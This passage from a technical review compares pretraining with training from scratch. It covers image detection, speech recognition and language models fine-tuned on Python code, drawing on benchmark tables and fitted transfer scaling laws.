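| BEiT (masked) | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Contrastive pretraining did worse than starting from random weights, as SimCLR had in 2020, and the gap was larger with the larger network. The two masked methods, BEiT and the masked autoencoder, did better than random weights, also by more with the larger network. BEiT may have had an advantage because it relies on a component trained on about 250 million other images, but the masked autoencoder did as well or better without such a component.

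In an error analysis, detectors from all five initializations classified objects about equally well once they had boxed them correctly. Those with masked pretraining missed fewer objects and placed boxes more accurately than those with contrastive or supervised pretraining. This may be because filling in a hidden patch requires the network to keep track of where things are, whereas giving two crops of an image the same representation does not.

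The following year, Li, Mao and colleagues (2022) used a simpler detector in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* and found that masked autoencoder pretraining gave larger gains over random initialization, 3.1 points with ViT-B and 4.6 with ViT-L. Supervised pretraining on the same ImageNet images gave results about half a point worse than random initialization.

### What moves the crossover point

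Training length had the largest measured effect. In the 2018 experiments, the pretrained network was 3.5 points ahead on all of COCO after the short schedule, which would put the crossover above 118,000 images. With the same network and data, the crossover fell below 10,000 images when schedules were long enough for the randomly initialized network to converge. He and colleagues calculated that the two networks see similar numbers of pixels in total on the longer schedule, because the pretrained one has already made about 100 passes over ImageNet.

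Longer training stops helping a randomly initialized model once it overfits. In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues saw signs of overfitting by 400 epochs for randomly initialized models and by 100 epochs for most pretrained ones. Pretraining made training roughly four times faster whether or not it improved the final score, so a team with limited compute may benefit from it well past the crossover.

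Strong augmentation lets training from scratch catch up with pretraining on smaller labelled sets, because it gives the network more varied images. Zoph and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7 detectors on the same 118,000 images with different levels of augmentation. Going from plain flips and crops to the strongest augmentation raised the AP of the randomly initialised network from 39.2 to 44.3 and that of the pretrained network from 39.5 to 43.3, so pretraining went from a 0.3-point advantage to a 1.0-point disadvantage. However, the masked autoencoder still beat training from scratch when both used strong augmentation, so augmentation doesn't replace everything that pretraining can provide.

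Pretraining helps larger networks up to larger labelled sets, provided that the pretraining suits the task, because larger networks overfit a given labelled set more easily. The gain from masked autoencoder pretraining rose with network size on both ImageNet and COCO, but the gain from supervised or contrastive pretraining did not rise with network size on COCO. In 2018, a ResNeXt-152 that used about four times the computation of the next largest ResNet in the experiment scored 50.9 on COCO from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining.

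The advantage of masked pretraining also depends on architecture, separately from size. Li and colleagues found that it beat supervised pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection by 4.0 points for the plain ViT-L but by 1.3 for MViTv2-L, a transformer that, like a convolutional network, processes an image at several scales. They suggest that masked pretraining makes up for structure that the plain transformer lacks, although they did not tune the method for MViTv2 and compared only one network of each kind.

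### Where the scores stand now

The best COCO scores have risen substantially since the crossover experiments. The 2020 figure comes from a single pass over each test image, while the others combine predictions from several resized copies of each image.

| Year | Source | Encoder and its starting point | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | He and colleagues | ResNeXt-152, random weights | 50.9 |
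| 2020 | Zoph and colleagues | SpineNet-190, self-training without ImageNet pretraining | 54.2 |
| 2022 | Li and colleagues | ViT-H, masked autoencoder | 61.3 |
| 2025 | *DINOv3* | 7-billion-weight ViT, self-distillation, frozen | 66.1 |

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) kept the self-supervised encoder frozen and trained only a detector of 100 million weights on its outputs. On COCO, it beat competing systems by a tiny margin. Those systems all fine-tuned their encoders and scored between 65.3 and 66.0. Siméoni and colleagues describe COCO as mostly saturated. On COCO-O, which has the same classes in unfamiliar kinds of image, the lead was wider, with 66.4 against 64.0 for the next best system.

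On ADE20k, a segmentation dataset with 150 categories, the frozen encoder reached 63.0 mIoU, matching the best fine-tuned system in the comparison. Both this result and the detection result used many labels from outside the target dataset. The detector first trained on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, and the segmentation model on about 240,000 labelled images from two other collections. A frozen self-supervised encoder can therefore match the best fine-tuned ones when labels are plentiful, which is a stronger result than a good score on a few hundred examples.

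Newer work mainly compares different kinds of pretraining. *CODI* (2026) reports COCO results for ViT-S, a small network. Supervised pretraining scored 46.2, while the self-supervised methods scored 48.4 (DINO), 49.4 (iBOT) and 49.9 (DINOv2). The new method, CODI, scored 50.4. The DINOv2 and CODI networks used slightly smaller image patches, which may account for some of their lead.

*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares encoders for segmenting outdoor scenes under one training recipe. A self-supervised DINOv3 encoder with 840 million weights scored 74.68%, and a supervised encoder with 3 billion scored 66.05%, but the two also differ in architecture. Among ViT-L encoders that differed only in pretraining method, scores spanned 4.7 points.

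These 2025 and 2026 comparisons do not include a network trained from scratch, so they show which pretraining is best but not how much it improves on no pretraining. For COCO, the closest measurements are still the ViT-L gains of 2.6 points in 2021 and 4.6 points in 2022, both using all labelled images.

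## Speech recognition from ten minutes to thousands of hours of transcripts

Labelled speech sets vary more in size than those from ImageNet or COCO, from ten minutes to tens of thousands of hours. Pretraining greatly reduced errors when transcripts were scarce and still helped with 34,000 hours of them. However, a crossover appeared in two experiments, one that pretrained on English audio for recognisers of other languages and one that built a recogniser for live speech with 65,000 hours of transcripts.

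Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Many of the results come from LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobook recordings with an easier test set ("clean") and a harder one ("other"). Below, 4.8/8.2 means 4.8% on the easier set and 8.2% on the harder one.

### From ten minutes to 960 hours

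*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combined masked prediction with contrastive learning. A small convolutional network turns the raw audio into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds, and pretraining hides about half of the lists. A transformer processes the rest and learns to pick the correct content for each hidden position from 101 candidates, 100 of them from other hidden positions in the same recording.

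"wav2vec 2.0: A Framework for Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representations" pretrained a network with 317 million weights on either the 960 hours of LibriSpeech audio or 53,200 hours from LibriVox, the audiobook archive behind LibriSpeech. The paper then fine-tuned the network on transcripts, but trained the same network from scratch only on all 960 labelled hours of LibriSpeech.

Baselines for the smaller sizes come from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They pretrained a Conformer, a transformer with added convolutions, on LibriSpeech's 960 hours with BEST-RQ. This method assigns each slice of audio to the nearest entry in a fixed random list and trains the network to predict the entries for hidden slices. The two studies used different networks and language models, so columns are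 comparable only within a study.

| Transcribed speech | wav2vec 2.0, 960 h unlabelled | wav2vec 2.0, 53,200 h unlabelled | Same network from scratch | Conformer, BEST-RQ | Same Conformer from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.8/10.8 | 4.8/8.2 | – | – | – |
| 1 hour | 3.9/7.6 | 2.9/5.8 | – | 8.1/16.9 | 90.1/93.0 |
| 10 hours | 3.2/6.1 | 2.6/4.9 | – | 5.7/12.6 | 17.8/39.2 |
| 100 hours | 2.3/5.0 | 2.0/4.0 | – | 4.2/10.1 | 5.0/14.7 |
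| 960 hours | 2.0/4.1 | 1.8/3.3 | 2.1/4.6 | – | – |

With one hour of transcripts, the Conformer trained from scratch learned almost nothing, although it trained for twice as many epochs as the pretrained one. On the harder test set, the pretrained Conformer did better with 10 hours than the one trained from scratch did with 100, so the label saving at 10 hours is above 9. On the easier set, the pretrained Conformer with 10 hours did slightly worse, with an error rate of 5.7% against 5.0%. The comparison is slightly biased towards pretraining, because Xu, Yang and colleagues ran the pretrained Conformer with five seeds and kept the best.

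The ten-minute result for wav2vec 2.0 depends heavily on a language model, a separate network that favours likely word sequences and was trained on a large amount of book text. Without one, the error rates were 40.2/38.7 instead of 4.8/8.2. With 960 labelled hours, the gain from pretraining looks smaller when a language model is used. On the harder set, pretraining on the larger pool lowered the error rate from 7.7 to 4.5 without a language model, but only from 4.6 to 3.3 with one.

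Increasing the unlabelled audio 55-fold reduced errors on the harder set by 20% to 24% at every labelled set size, with no plateau in this range. Some of that improvement may come from longer pretraining, which ran for 600,000 steps on the larger pool and 250,000 on the smaller.

Pretraining on the same 960 hours of transcribed audio lowered the error rate from 2.1/4.6 to 2.0/4.1. A Conformer that other researchers had trained from scratch scored 1.9/3.9. So without extra audio, a better architecture reduced errors at least as much as pretraining did.

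Kutsakov, Maximenko and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in Russian in *GigaAM*, with up to 2,000 transcribed hours. They pretrained a Conformer with 240 million weights on 100,000 hours of audio. One of the methods they tried, HuBERT, sorts slices of audio into clusters and trains the network to predict the clusters of hidden slices. The table gives word error rates averaged over several test sets.

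| Transcribed speech | From scratch | BEST-RQ | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | – | 16.80 | 19.38 | 16.70 |
| 20 hours | 76.78 | 9.90 | 10.66 | 8.48 |
| 200 hours | 21.12 | 6.47 | 6.60 | 5.19 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.71 | 5.18 | 4.62 | 3.66 |

HuBERT did better with 200 hours of transcripts than training from scratch did with 2,000, so pretraining again saved more than nine hours of transcripts for each hour used. With all 2,000 hours, the gain from pretraining ranged from 0.5 points for BEST-RQ to 2.1 for HuBERT.

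A fourth method, HuBERT-CTC, had an error rate of 7.41 with two hours of transcripts, less than half that of the others. But its clusters came from a recogniser that had already trained on transcripts, evidently all 2,000 hours, since the error rate given for that recogniser is the 4.62 in the table. Its scores at the smaller sizes are therefore not evidence of how well a method can do with only two or twenty labelled hours.

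Kutsakov and colleagues also tested a regularisation method for fine-tuning. It reduced the errors of a network with 30 million weights by 17.0% when the network was trained from scratch, but by only 1.5% after full pretraining. At least for small networks, part of the gain from pretraining came from preventing overfitting, and a method that needs less computation could provide some of that gain.

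### Adding machine-made transcripts

In self-training, a first recogniser transcribes the unlabelled audio, and a final network learns from these pseudo-labels as well as the human transcripts. In *Self-training and Pre-training are Complementary for Speech Recognition*, Xu, Baevski and colleagues (2020) used a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model as the first recogniser and compared the result with wav2vec 2.0 alone.

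With ten minutes of human transcripts, adding self-training to wav2vec 2.0 lowered the error rate from 6.8/10.8 to 4.0/7.2 using 960 hours of unlabelled audio, and from 5.2/8.6 to 3.0/5.2 using 53,200 hours. With 100 hours of transcripts, the 960-hour pool was too small to help. The error rate was 2.3/5.0 with wav2vec 2.0 alone and 2.4/5.0 with the better of two self-training variants. The 53,200-hour pool still lowered the error rate, from 2.0/4.0 to 1.9/3.6.

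To explain this, they kept the pseudo-labelled pool at 8.6 times the size of the labelled set. Self-training then reduced errors by 6% to 11% at every labelled set size from ten minutes to 100 hours, and they concluded that the ratio of unlabelled to labelled data matters more than the number of labels. This resembles Trinh and colleagues' ten-to-one rule for images. However, the error rates before self-training match those Baevski and colleagues reported for a model pretrained on all 960 hours. Only the pseudo-labelled pool shrank with the labelled set, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit of pretraining depends on the ratio.

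Some of the improvement also came from text, because the language model helped produce the pseudo-labels from which the final network learned. With ten minutes of labels, self-training reduced the error rate on the harder set from 38.7% to 6.5% when decoded without a language model.

With all 960 hours labelled, the best final network started from random weights and scored 1.5/3.1, compared with 1.8/3.3 for a pretrained network fine-tuned on the same pseudo-labels. The two had different architectures, but the result shows that pretraining can help produce transcripts even when the final network doesn't inherit the pretrained weights.

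### Tens of thousands of labelled hours

Companies train recognisers on far more transcripts than LibriSpeech has. *BigSSL* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2021) used the wav2vec 2.0 method to pretrain Conformers with 600 million to 8 billion weights on about 900,000 hours of YouTube audio, then fine-tuned them on up to 34,000 transcribed hours of English voice searches. The best error rates were 6.9% with 100 labelled hours, 5.0% with 1,000 and 4.1% with 34,000. The previous best system, trained on all 34,000 hours, had scored 4.8%. The 100-hour and 1,000-hour results also relied on a language model, and the 100-hour result on self-training.

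These scores combine the effects of pretraining and network size. In a comparison of the 600-million-weight Conformer with and without pretraining, the gain from pretraining shrank as labels increased but remained at 34,000 hours. Adding self-training to pretraining no longer helped at 34,000 hours.

Earlier work on LibriSpeech found that, without pretraining, larger Conformers did worse than smaller ones. With 34,000 labelled hours, a 1-billion-weight Conformer trained from scratch did no worse than a 600-million-weight one. The 8-billion-weight network failed to train from scratch, so its gain from pretraining is unknown.

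Zhang, Park and colleagues trained speech recognisers for Hungarian, Taiwanese Mandarin and Hindi, with 9,000, 20,000 and 27,000 labelled hours respectively. Pretraining on 926,000 hours of English audio helped when they used 100 or 1,000 labelled hours but hurt when they used the full sets. Pretraining on the target language still helped Hungarian and Mandarin at full size, even though the Hungarian pretraining set had less than half as much audio as the English one.

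Pretraining on English can greatly improve speech recognition in another language when labels are scarce. *Applying Wav2vec2.0 to Speech Recognition in Various Low-Resource Languages* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 15 hours of transcribed Mandarin phone calls. The character error rate was 79.34% when training from scratch and 36.06% after self-supervised pretraining on English audiobooks. Supervised pretraining on 150 hours of similar Mandarin calls gave 37.62%.

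In *UniSpeech at scale*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a crossover within English. They had 65,000 transcribed hours and added 155,000 unlabelled hours from other settings, such as accented speech and noisy recordings. They pretrained one network only on a contrastive task like wav2vec 2.0's, and another, UniSpeech, on both that task and transcribing the labelled hours. They then trained both on the 65,000 hours in the same way as a network trained from scratch.

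| Test speech | From scratch | Contrastive pretraining | UniSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 uses covered by the transcripts | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.16 |
| Conversations at a low sampling rate | 27.69 | 27.96 | 23.49 |
| About 20 accents | 16.18 | 16.61 | 15.52 |
| Overall average | 13.46 | 13.84 | 13.03 |

Contrastive pretraining did worse than no pretraining on all nine test sets. The difference on familiar speech is small and could be due to chance, but on New Zealand English it was 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues tested only one labelled set size, so the point at which pretraining stops helping could be anywhere below 65,000 hours.

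They suggest that the cause may be a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their recogniser transcribes speech as it arrives, so during fine-tuning it could use only a fraction of a second of later audio, while in pretraining it had the whole recording. The networks in *BigSSL* were larger, had nearly six times as much unlabelled audio and did not have to transcribe live. Any of these differences could explain why pretraining still helped in *BigSSL* with 34,000 hours of transcripts.

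UniSpeech's gain was 2% on speech like the labelled data and 15% on conversations recorded at a low sampling rate, which appeared only in the unlabelled data. A crossover measured on test speech like the labelled data can therefore hide a benefit on other kinds of speech.

### Comparisons with large supervised recognisers

The main alternative to self-supervised pretraining is weak supervision, which means training on a very large set of imperfect transcripts. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, learned from 680,000 hours of such data. In *Google USM* (2023), Zhang, Han and colleagues instead pretrained a Conformer with 2 billion weights on 12 million unlabelled hours, then trained it on 90,000 transcribed hours and 100,000 hours of English pseudo-labels. The model's two versions had word error rates of 19.0% and 18.7% on YouTube videos in 18 languages, compared with 27.8% for Whisper.

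USM also trained on YouTube audio, which favours it on that test. It still did better on SpeechStew, a mix of seven English datasets that neither system had trained on, with an error rate of 10.5% against 11.5%. But the two systems differ in architecture, size and data, so the result shows that fewer transcripts can be enough, not how much pretraining contributed.

The 2025 comparison in *GigaAM* has a similar limitation. Its Russian recogniser had an error rate of 5.5% on Russian LibriSpeech, compared with 9.5% for Whisper-large-v3, but GigaAM had been fine-tuned on that dataset's training recordings. XLS-R, a self-supervised model also fine-tuned for Russian, had an error rate of 16.1%, so self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning doesn't always beat Whisper.

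*Wav2vec-S* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a more controlled test. It compares models pretrained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, either with transcripts (supervised pretraining) or without them (wav2vec 2.0), then fine-tuned on six other datasets, two of them not in English. With one hour of fine-tuning data, the average error rates were almost equal, at 32.2% for supervised pretraining and 31.9% for wav2vec 2.0. With ten hours, the averages were 21.9% for supervised pretraining and 15.2% for wav2vec 2.0, which had the lower error rate on all six datasets.

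Developers still pretrain when they have plenty of transcripts. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (McCann Ramirez, Chkhetiani and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial system pretrained on 12.5 million hours of speech, then trained on 188,000 hours with human transcripts and 1.6 million hours with pseudo-labels. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) uses wav2vec 2.0 to pretrain a network of 7 billion weights on 4.3 million hours of speech in more than 1,600 languages, many of which lack large sets of transcripts.

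### How much more unlabelled audio helps

The choice of pretraining recordings can matter as well as their number. Zhang, Han and colleagues added about 100,000 hours in 513 less common languages to USM's 12 million, an increase of less than 1%. The share of wrong characters fell from 7.9% to 7.4% on a 102-language test and from 9.5% to 8.5% on 27 newly covered languages. However, *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) found that making the pretraining audio more diverse in speakers, acoustics or language content did not significantly improve recognition.

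Kutsakov and colleagues found that error rates with HuBERT-CTC barely changed between 6,000 and 100,000 hours of unlabelled audio and rose noticeably only when they cut the pool to 1,000 hours. They attribute this to the method, which transfers what an existing recogniser has learned and needs little audio to do so. Methods that learn from audio alone may not show the same plateau.

The closest thing to a scaling law is in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), by Droppo and Elibol. They trained 21 transformers of different sizes on 134 to 23,000 hours of household voice commands to predict the next slices of audio. A power law with a floor fitted the loss well. The exponent for data was only 0.019, so reducing the loss above the floor by 5% takes 14 times as much audio. The 170-fold increase from 134 to 23,000 hours would reduce it by about 10%.

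This law predicts the pretraining loss, and Droppo and Elibol left its relation to recognition errors for later work. The word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 fell by 20% or more with 55 times the audio, which suggests that transcription can improve clearly even when the pretraining loss barely changes, although the two studies used different pretraining tasks.

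## Language models pretrained on text and then trained on Python code

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of pretraining, whereas the only formula fitted in the speech experiments predicted the pretraining loss. They used language models trained first on English text and then on Python code. Their formula gives the extra Python data that a network trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one.

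A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After pretraining on text, the networks trained on the same task with Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. This final task needed no labels, so the amount of Python takes the place of the labelled set size. The score is the cross-entropy loss on Python files kept out of training, which is lower when the network gives the actual next token a higher probability.

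### Three training routes and one measurement

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers in three ways:

- from scratch on Python
- on ordinary text (web pages, books and Wikipedia), then on Python
- on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, such as C and Java, then on Python

The number of weights and the amount of Python code each varied by a factor of about 10,000. Each network trained until its loss on held-out Python code stopped improving, so the networks trained from scratch were not stopped too early.

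The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a network trained from scratch needs to reach the same loss as a pretrained network of the same size. Comparing the two networks' loss curves gives D_T. In one example, a network with 40 million weights, pretrained on text, learned from 300,000 characters of Python, and a network trained from scratch needed about 300 million characters to reach the same loss. The difference, D_T, is about 1,000 times D_F, the amount of Python used for fine-tuning. The ratio D_T/D_F is the label saving U, with characters of Python in place of labels.

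### The formula and its exponents

When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law in both the amount of Python and the size of the network:

D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constants are:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

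The exponent β is 0.38, which means that a network with ten times as many weights transfers 10^0.38, or 2.4, times as much effective data. β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, so Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends on the architecture and the target data, and that it measures how well the architecture generalises to Python.

The exponent α describes how the value of pretraining changes with the amount of Python training data. If α were 0, pretraining would be worth a fixed number of Python characters regardless of how much Python the network then saw, whereas an α of 1 would mean that pretraining multiplied the Python dataset by a fixed factor. At α = 0.18, ten times more Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as a sign that the pretraining data are closer to the target. That fits the lower α for pretraining that included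 other programming languages, but two kinds of pretraining and one target are little evidence for a general rule.

The constant k, which sets the overall level, is 11 times larger when pretraining includes code, so with almost no Python to train on, mixed pretraining is worth 11 times as much as text alone. Mixed pretraining also has a smaller α, so its advantage shrinks as the Python dataset grows, to a factor of 3.8 at 300,000 characters and 2.6 at 30 million.

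For the network with 40 million weights, pretrained on text, N^0.38 is about 774, and multiplying by k gives 14.7 million. With 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is about 142 million characters. Dividing by D_F gives a data multiplier of about 470. The measured value in the example was nearer 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two at a single point, though it follows the trend over several orders of magnitude.

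| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T after text | Data multiplier after text | Data multiplier after text and other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 470 | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 230 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 28 |

The multiplier is k·N^β/D_F^(1−α), so with text pretraining it is proportional to 1/D_F^0.82. A hundred times more Python divides it by 100^0.82, or about 44, from 470 to 11. D_T more than doubles over the same range, so pretraining is worth more characters of Python when the Python dataset is larger, but far fewer relative to the dataset's size.

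The law also explains why pretraining helps large networks more. On a small, fixed amount of Python, larger networks trained from scratch stopped improving because they were limited by data. Pretrained networks kept improving with size, though more slowly than they would have with plenty of Python. For text pretraining, β is about twice α, so multiplying the number of weights by ten raises D_T about as much as multiplying the amount of Python by a hundred.

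Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining on English text came from the text itself rather than from any Python mixed into it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-pretrained networks did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. The researchers added that much real Python to the pretraining data. If Python already in the text had explained the original result, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times.

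### Where the law stops, and ossification

The formula applies only when the Python dataset is small for the size of the network. Hernandez and colleagues define D(N) as the amount of Python a network of size N needs to reach 99% of the performance it would have with unlimited Python. They count a dataset as small if it is at most 10% of D(N). Above that limit, the measurements no longer follow the formula closely.

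Measurement is part of the problem, because the from-scratch curve is almost flat near D(N), so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in characters. Hernandez and colleagues also suspect that training settings matter more when data is plentiful, and they did little tuning.

The formula gives a positive D_T for any amount of Python, so it can never predict that training from scratch will do better than pretraining. But in the experiments, networks with 1 million weights did better from scratch when they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. At that point, the text formula still predicts a D_T of about 100 million characters, equivalent to doubling the dataset.

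Hernandez and colleagues call this loss of performance ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which further training cannot fully adapt them. Small pretrained networks never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times D(N). This effect is stronger than the crossovers in which pretraining only stops helping, but the damage may be avoidable. The experiment used training settings from earlier work on training language models from scratch on text, and did not test whether other settings would let the pretrained networks recover. Large networks might also behave differently.

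Hernandez and colleagues extended the formula to a single character of Python and a network the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The formula predicts that text pretraining alone is equivalent to training on 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples multiply this amount by 2.8. They suggest this may be why large language models learn from a few examples in a prompt. The estimate extrapolates the formula by a factor of about 100 in network size and 100,000 in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as if they were training data.

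### A law with a transfer gap

The formula has no term for pretraining set size, so it can't show where more text stops helping. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a law that includes one:

L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning tokens, E is the floor, and G is the transfer gap. The exponents α and β are unrelated to those in the Python formula. As p grows, A·p^(−α) approaches zero and G remains, so G measures the part of the loss on one kind of data that pretraining on another kind can never remove. Only fine-tuning data can reduce that part.

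Barnett used a 2.8-billion-weight model from Pythia, a public family of language models released with copies saved throughout training. He fine-tuned 15 of these copies on five datasets, in 750 runs. One dataset, an encyclopedia of invented biographies, was written by another language model so that its facts could not have appeared in pretraining.

The last column of the table is calculated from his fitted constants, for the final copy at 143,000 steps. It shows how much of the loss above the floor would disappear if pretraining on the same kind of text continued without limit.

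| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | β | Floor E | Still removable by more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 7% |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 2% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 20% |

The model had almost reached a plateau on the encyclopedia, because more web text cannot teach it newly invented facts. The mathematics papers had the smallest gap, although they appeared after the pretraining data was collected. The gap was larger for the Enron emails, even though they were in the pretraining data.

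G is hard to interpret alone. The genome has a smaller gap than a statistics textbook, even though DNA is much further from English. Barnett points to the genome's high floor, which suggests that the sequence has little structure for a model to learn. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining transfers well or that there was little to transfer.

The two laws disagree about what happens as target data grows. Under Barnett's law, a model without pretraining has A in place of A·p^(−α). Setting the two losses equal gives the amount of data f′ that this model would need:

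f′/f = [(A + G)/(A·p^(−α) + G)]^(1/β)

The right-hand side does not contain f, so under Barnett's law pretraining multiplies the dataset by a constant factor, but in the Python experiments the multiplier fell steeply. For the encyclopedia, the constant would be more than 10^16, which is implausible. The law may describe the later stages of pretraining well, but it is unsuitable for comparing a pretrained model with an untrained one.

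Barnett also fine-tuned on much less data, 10 to 1,100 tokens, while the smallest Python dataset had 100,000. He tested only one model size, so he could not check his suspicion that larger models have smaller gaps. Estimating such a law takes little computation. All 750 runs together used less than a millionth of the computation used to train Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta.

Whether a pretrained model improves faster or slower than one trained from scratch also depends on whether the pretraining set grows with the target data. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and tests the same idea on language models. When the pretraining data grew with the target data, the loss of fine-tuned models could fall faster than that of models trained on the target data alone. This advantage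 held over the early part of the range and weakened when the models trained longer on the target data. In the Python experiments the pretraining set was fixed, so its relative value had to shrink as Python was added.

### Continuing pretraining in a new language

The Python datasets were small by the standards of language modelling. Developers who adapt an English model to another language may have tens of billions of tokens. *Breaking Language Barriers* (Zheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the advantage of pretraining persists at that scale. They trained models with about 50 million to 5.5 billion weights on Chinese, using about 20 tokens per weight and starting either from random weights or from an English model of the same size.

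Starting from a model pretrained on English saved 25% to 50% of the training tokens needed to reach a given loss. With 5.5 billion weights, the pretrained model needed 70 billion Chinese tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 110 billion. The effective data transferred is therefore 40 billion tokens, and the label saving is 0.57. This label saving is far below the multipliers for small Python datasets, but training on 40 billion tokens takes a great deal of computation.

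Zheng and colleagues found that the effective data transferred grew roughly in proportion to the number of Chinese tokens used, while in the Python experiments it grew only as the 0.18th power of the number of Python tokens. This may be because Zheng and colleagues measured loss during training on a growing stream of text, whereas the Python networks trained on datasets of fixed size until they stopped improving.

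They also adapted a standard scaling law to continued pretraining. The loss from scratch is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. For models that start from English, they replaced the last term with B′/(D^β′·N^γ), which lets larger models benefit more. Fitting gave β = 0.30 from scratch and β′ = 0.20 with γ = 0.08 after English.

The data term falls faster when training from scratch than after pretraining, so the two loss curves must eventually meet. The published constants put the crossover for the largest model at about 10 billion tokens, but the pretrained model was still far ahead at 70 billion. A second fit, of loss against total computation, puts it at around 10^57 operations, more than anyone could ever perform. Neither fit can locate the crossover, because small errors in the exponents move it enormously.

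Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) observed the crossover directly in *ATLAS*. They trained models with 2 billion weights on single languages, starting either from scratch or from a multilingual model. The models that started from the multilingual model were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This is compatible with the English-to-Chinese experiment, because its models of that size were trained on only about 40 billion tokens.

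The computation at which training from scratch overtook pretraining grew as N^1.65, where N is the number of weights. Computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the number of tokens at the crossover grows as N^0.65, and doubling the network's size multiplies that number by about 1.6. This agrees with the results for images, where suitable pretraining kept helping up to larger datasets when the network was larger.

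Longpre and colleagues have no explanation for why the curves cross. They note that the multilingual starting model was trained on only 1 billion tokens, and that a different or longer-trained one would move the crossover. The token range is therefore specific to this starting model.

These comparisons leave out the computation used for pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a pretrained model but not for a developer who runs both stages. *M³ Scaling Law* (Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada, 2026) compared training recipes that used the same total computation, pairing English with Japanese, Indonesian or Swahili as the target language. Training only on the target language worked best when its corpus was large. With a small corpus, the best recipe was to train first on mostly English and then concentrate the target language in a second stage. Mixing the languages evenly throughout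 was never best. The point at which the best recipe changed depended on the computation budget as well as the corpus.

Under their fitted law, if one token in eight is in the target language, mixing those tokens evenly throughout training raises the loss by about 24% compared with training on the same total number of tokens entirely in that language. Saving them for a final stage raises it by about 9%. The experiments used one run per setting and fixed learning rates that might not suit two-stage training.

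### When to introduce the specialised data

All these recipes keep at least some of the target data until the end. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, tests also mixing it into pretraining from the start. The base model had 1 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens, which were either all general web text or included 0.1% to 5% from a specialised dataset, repeated many times. Both versions then trained on the specialised dataset alone until the test loss began to rise.

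With about 300 million specialised tokens, early mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0% for written music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Though these percentages are small, the mixed version needed 1.75, 1.56 and 1.40 times fewer pretraining tokens respectively to match the best result of ordinary pretraining. On the proofs, the 1-billion-weight model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-weight model pretrained without proofs.

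DatologyAI attributes the gain to regularisation. A model fine-tuned on only a small specialised dataset soon begins to memorise it, but when the same examples are scattered through general text during pretraining, the model can see them dozens of times with much less overfitting. A model that had seen the music 33 times in this way overfitted less during fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time.

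The benefit of early mixing depends on the size of the specialised dataset. With 40 billion pretraining tokens, it helped for music datasets of 3 million, 30 million and 300 million tokens. With 120 billion or more, the gain kept growing for the largest dataset but shrank or turned negative for the two smaller ones, because even a 0.1% share of music repeated the data too many times. For the 30-million-token dataset, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. For the smallest dataset, the model overfitted at a 1% share even when the music was added that late.

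A single power law can't describe a test loss that falls and then rises, so DatologyAI modeled the test loss as the sum of two. One describes the training loss, which falls as pretraining continues, and the other describes the gap between training and test loss, which grows. They fitted this formula to runs with up to 5% music, and it correctly predicted that a run with 10% music would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

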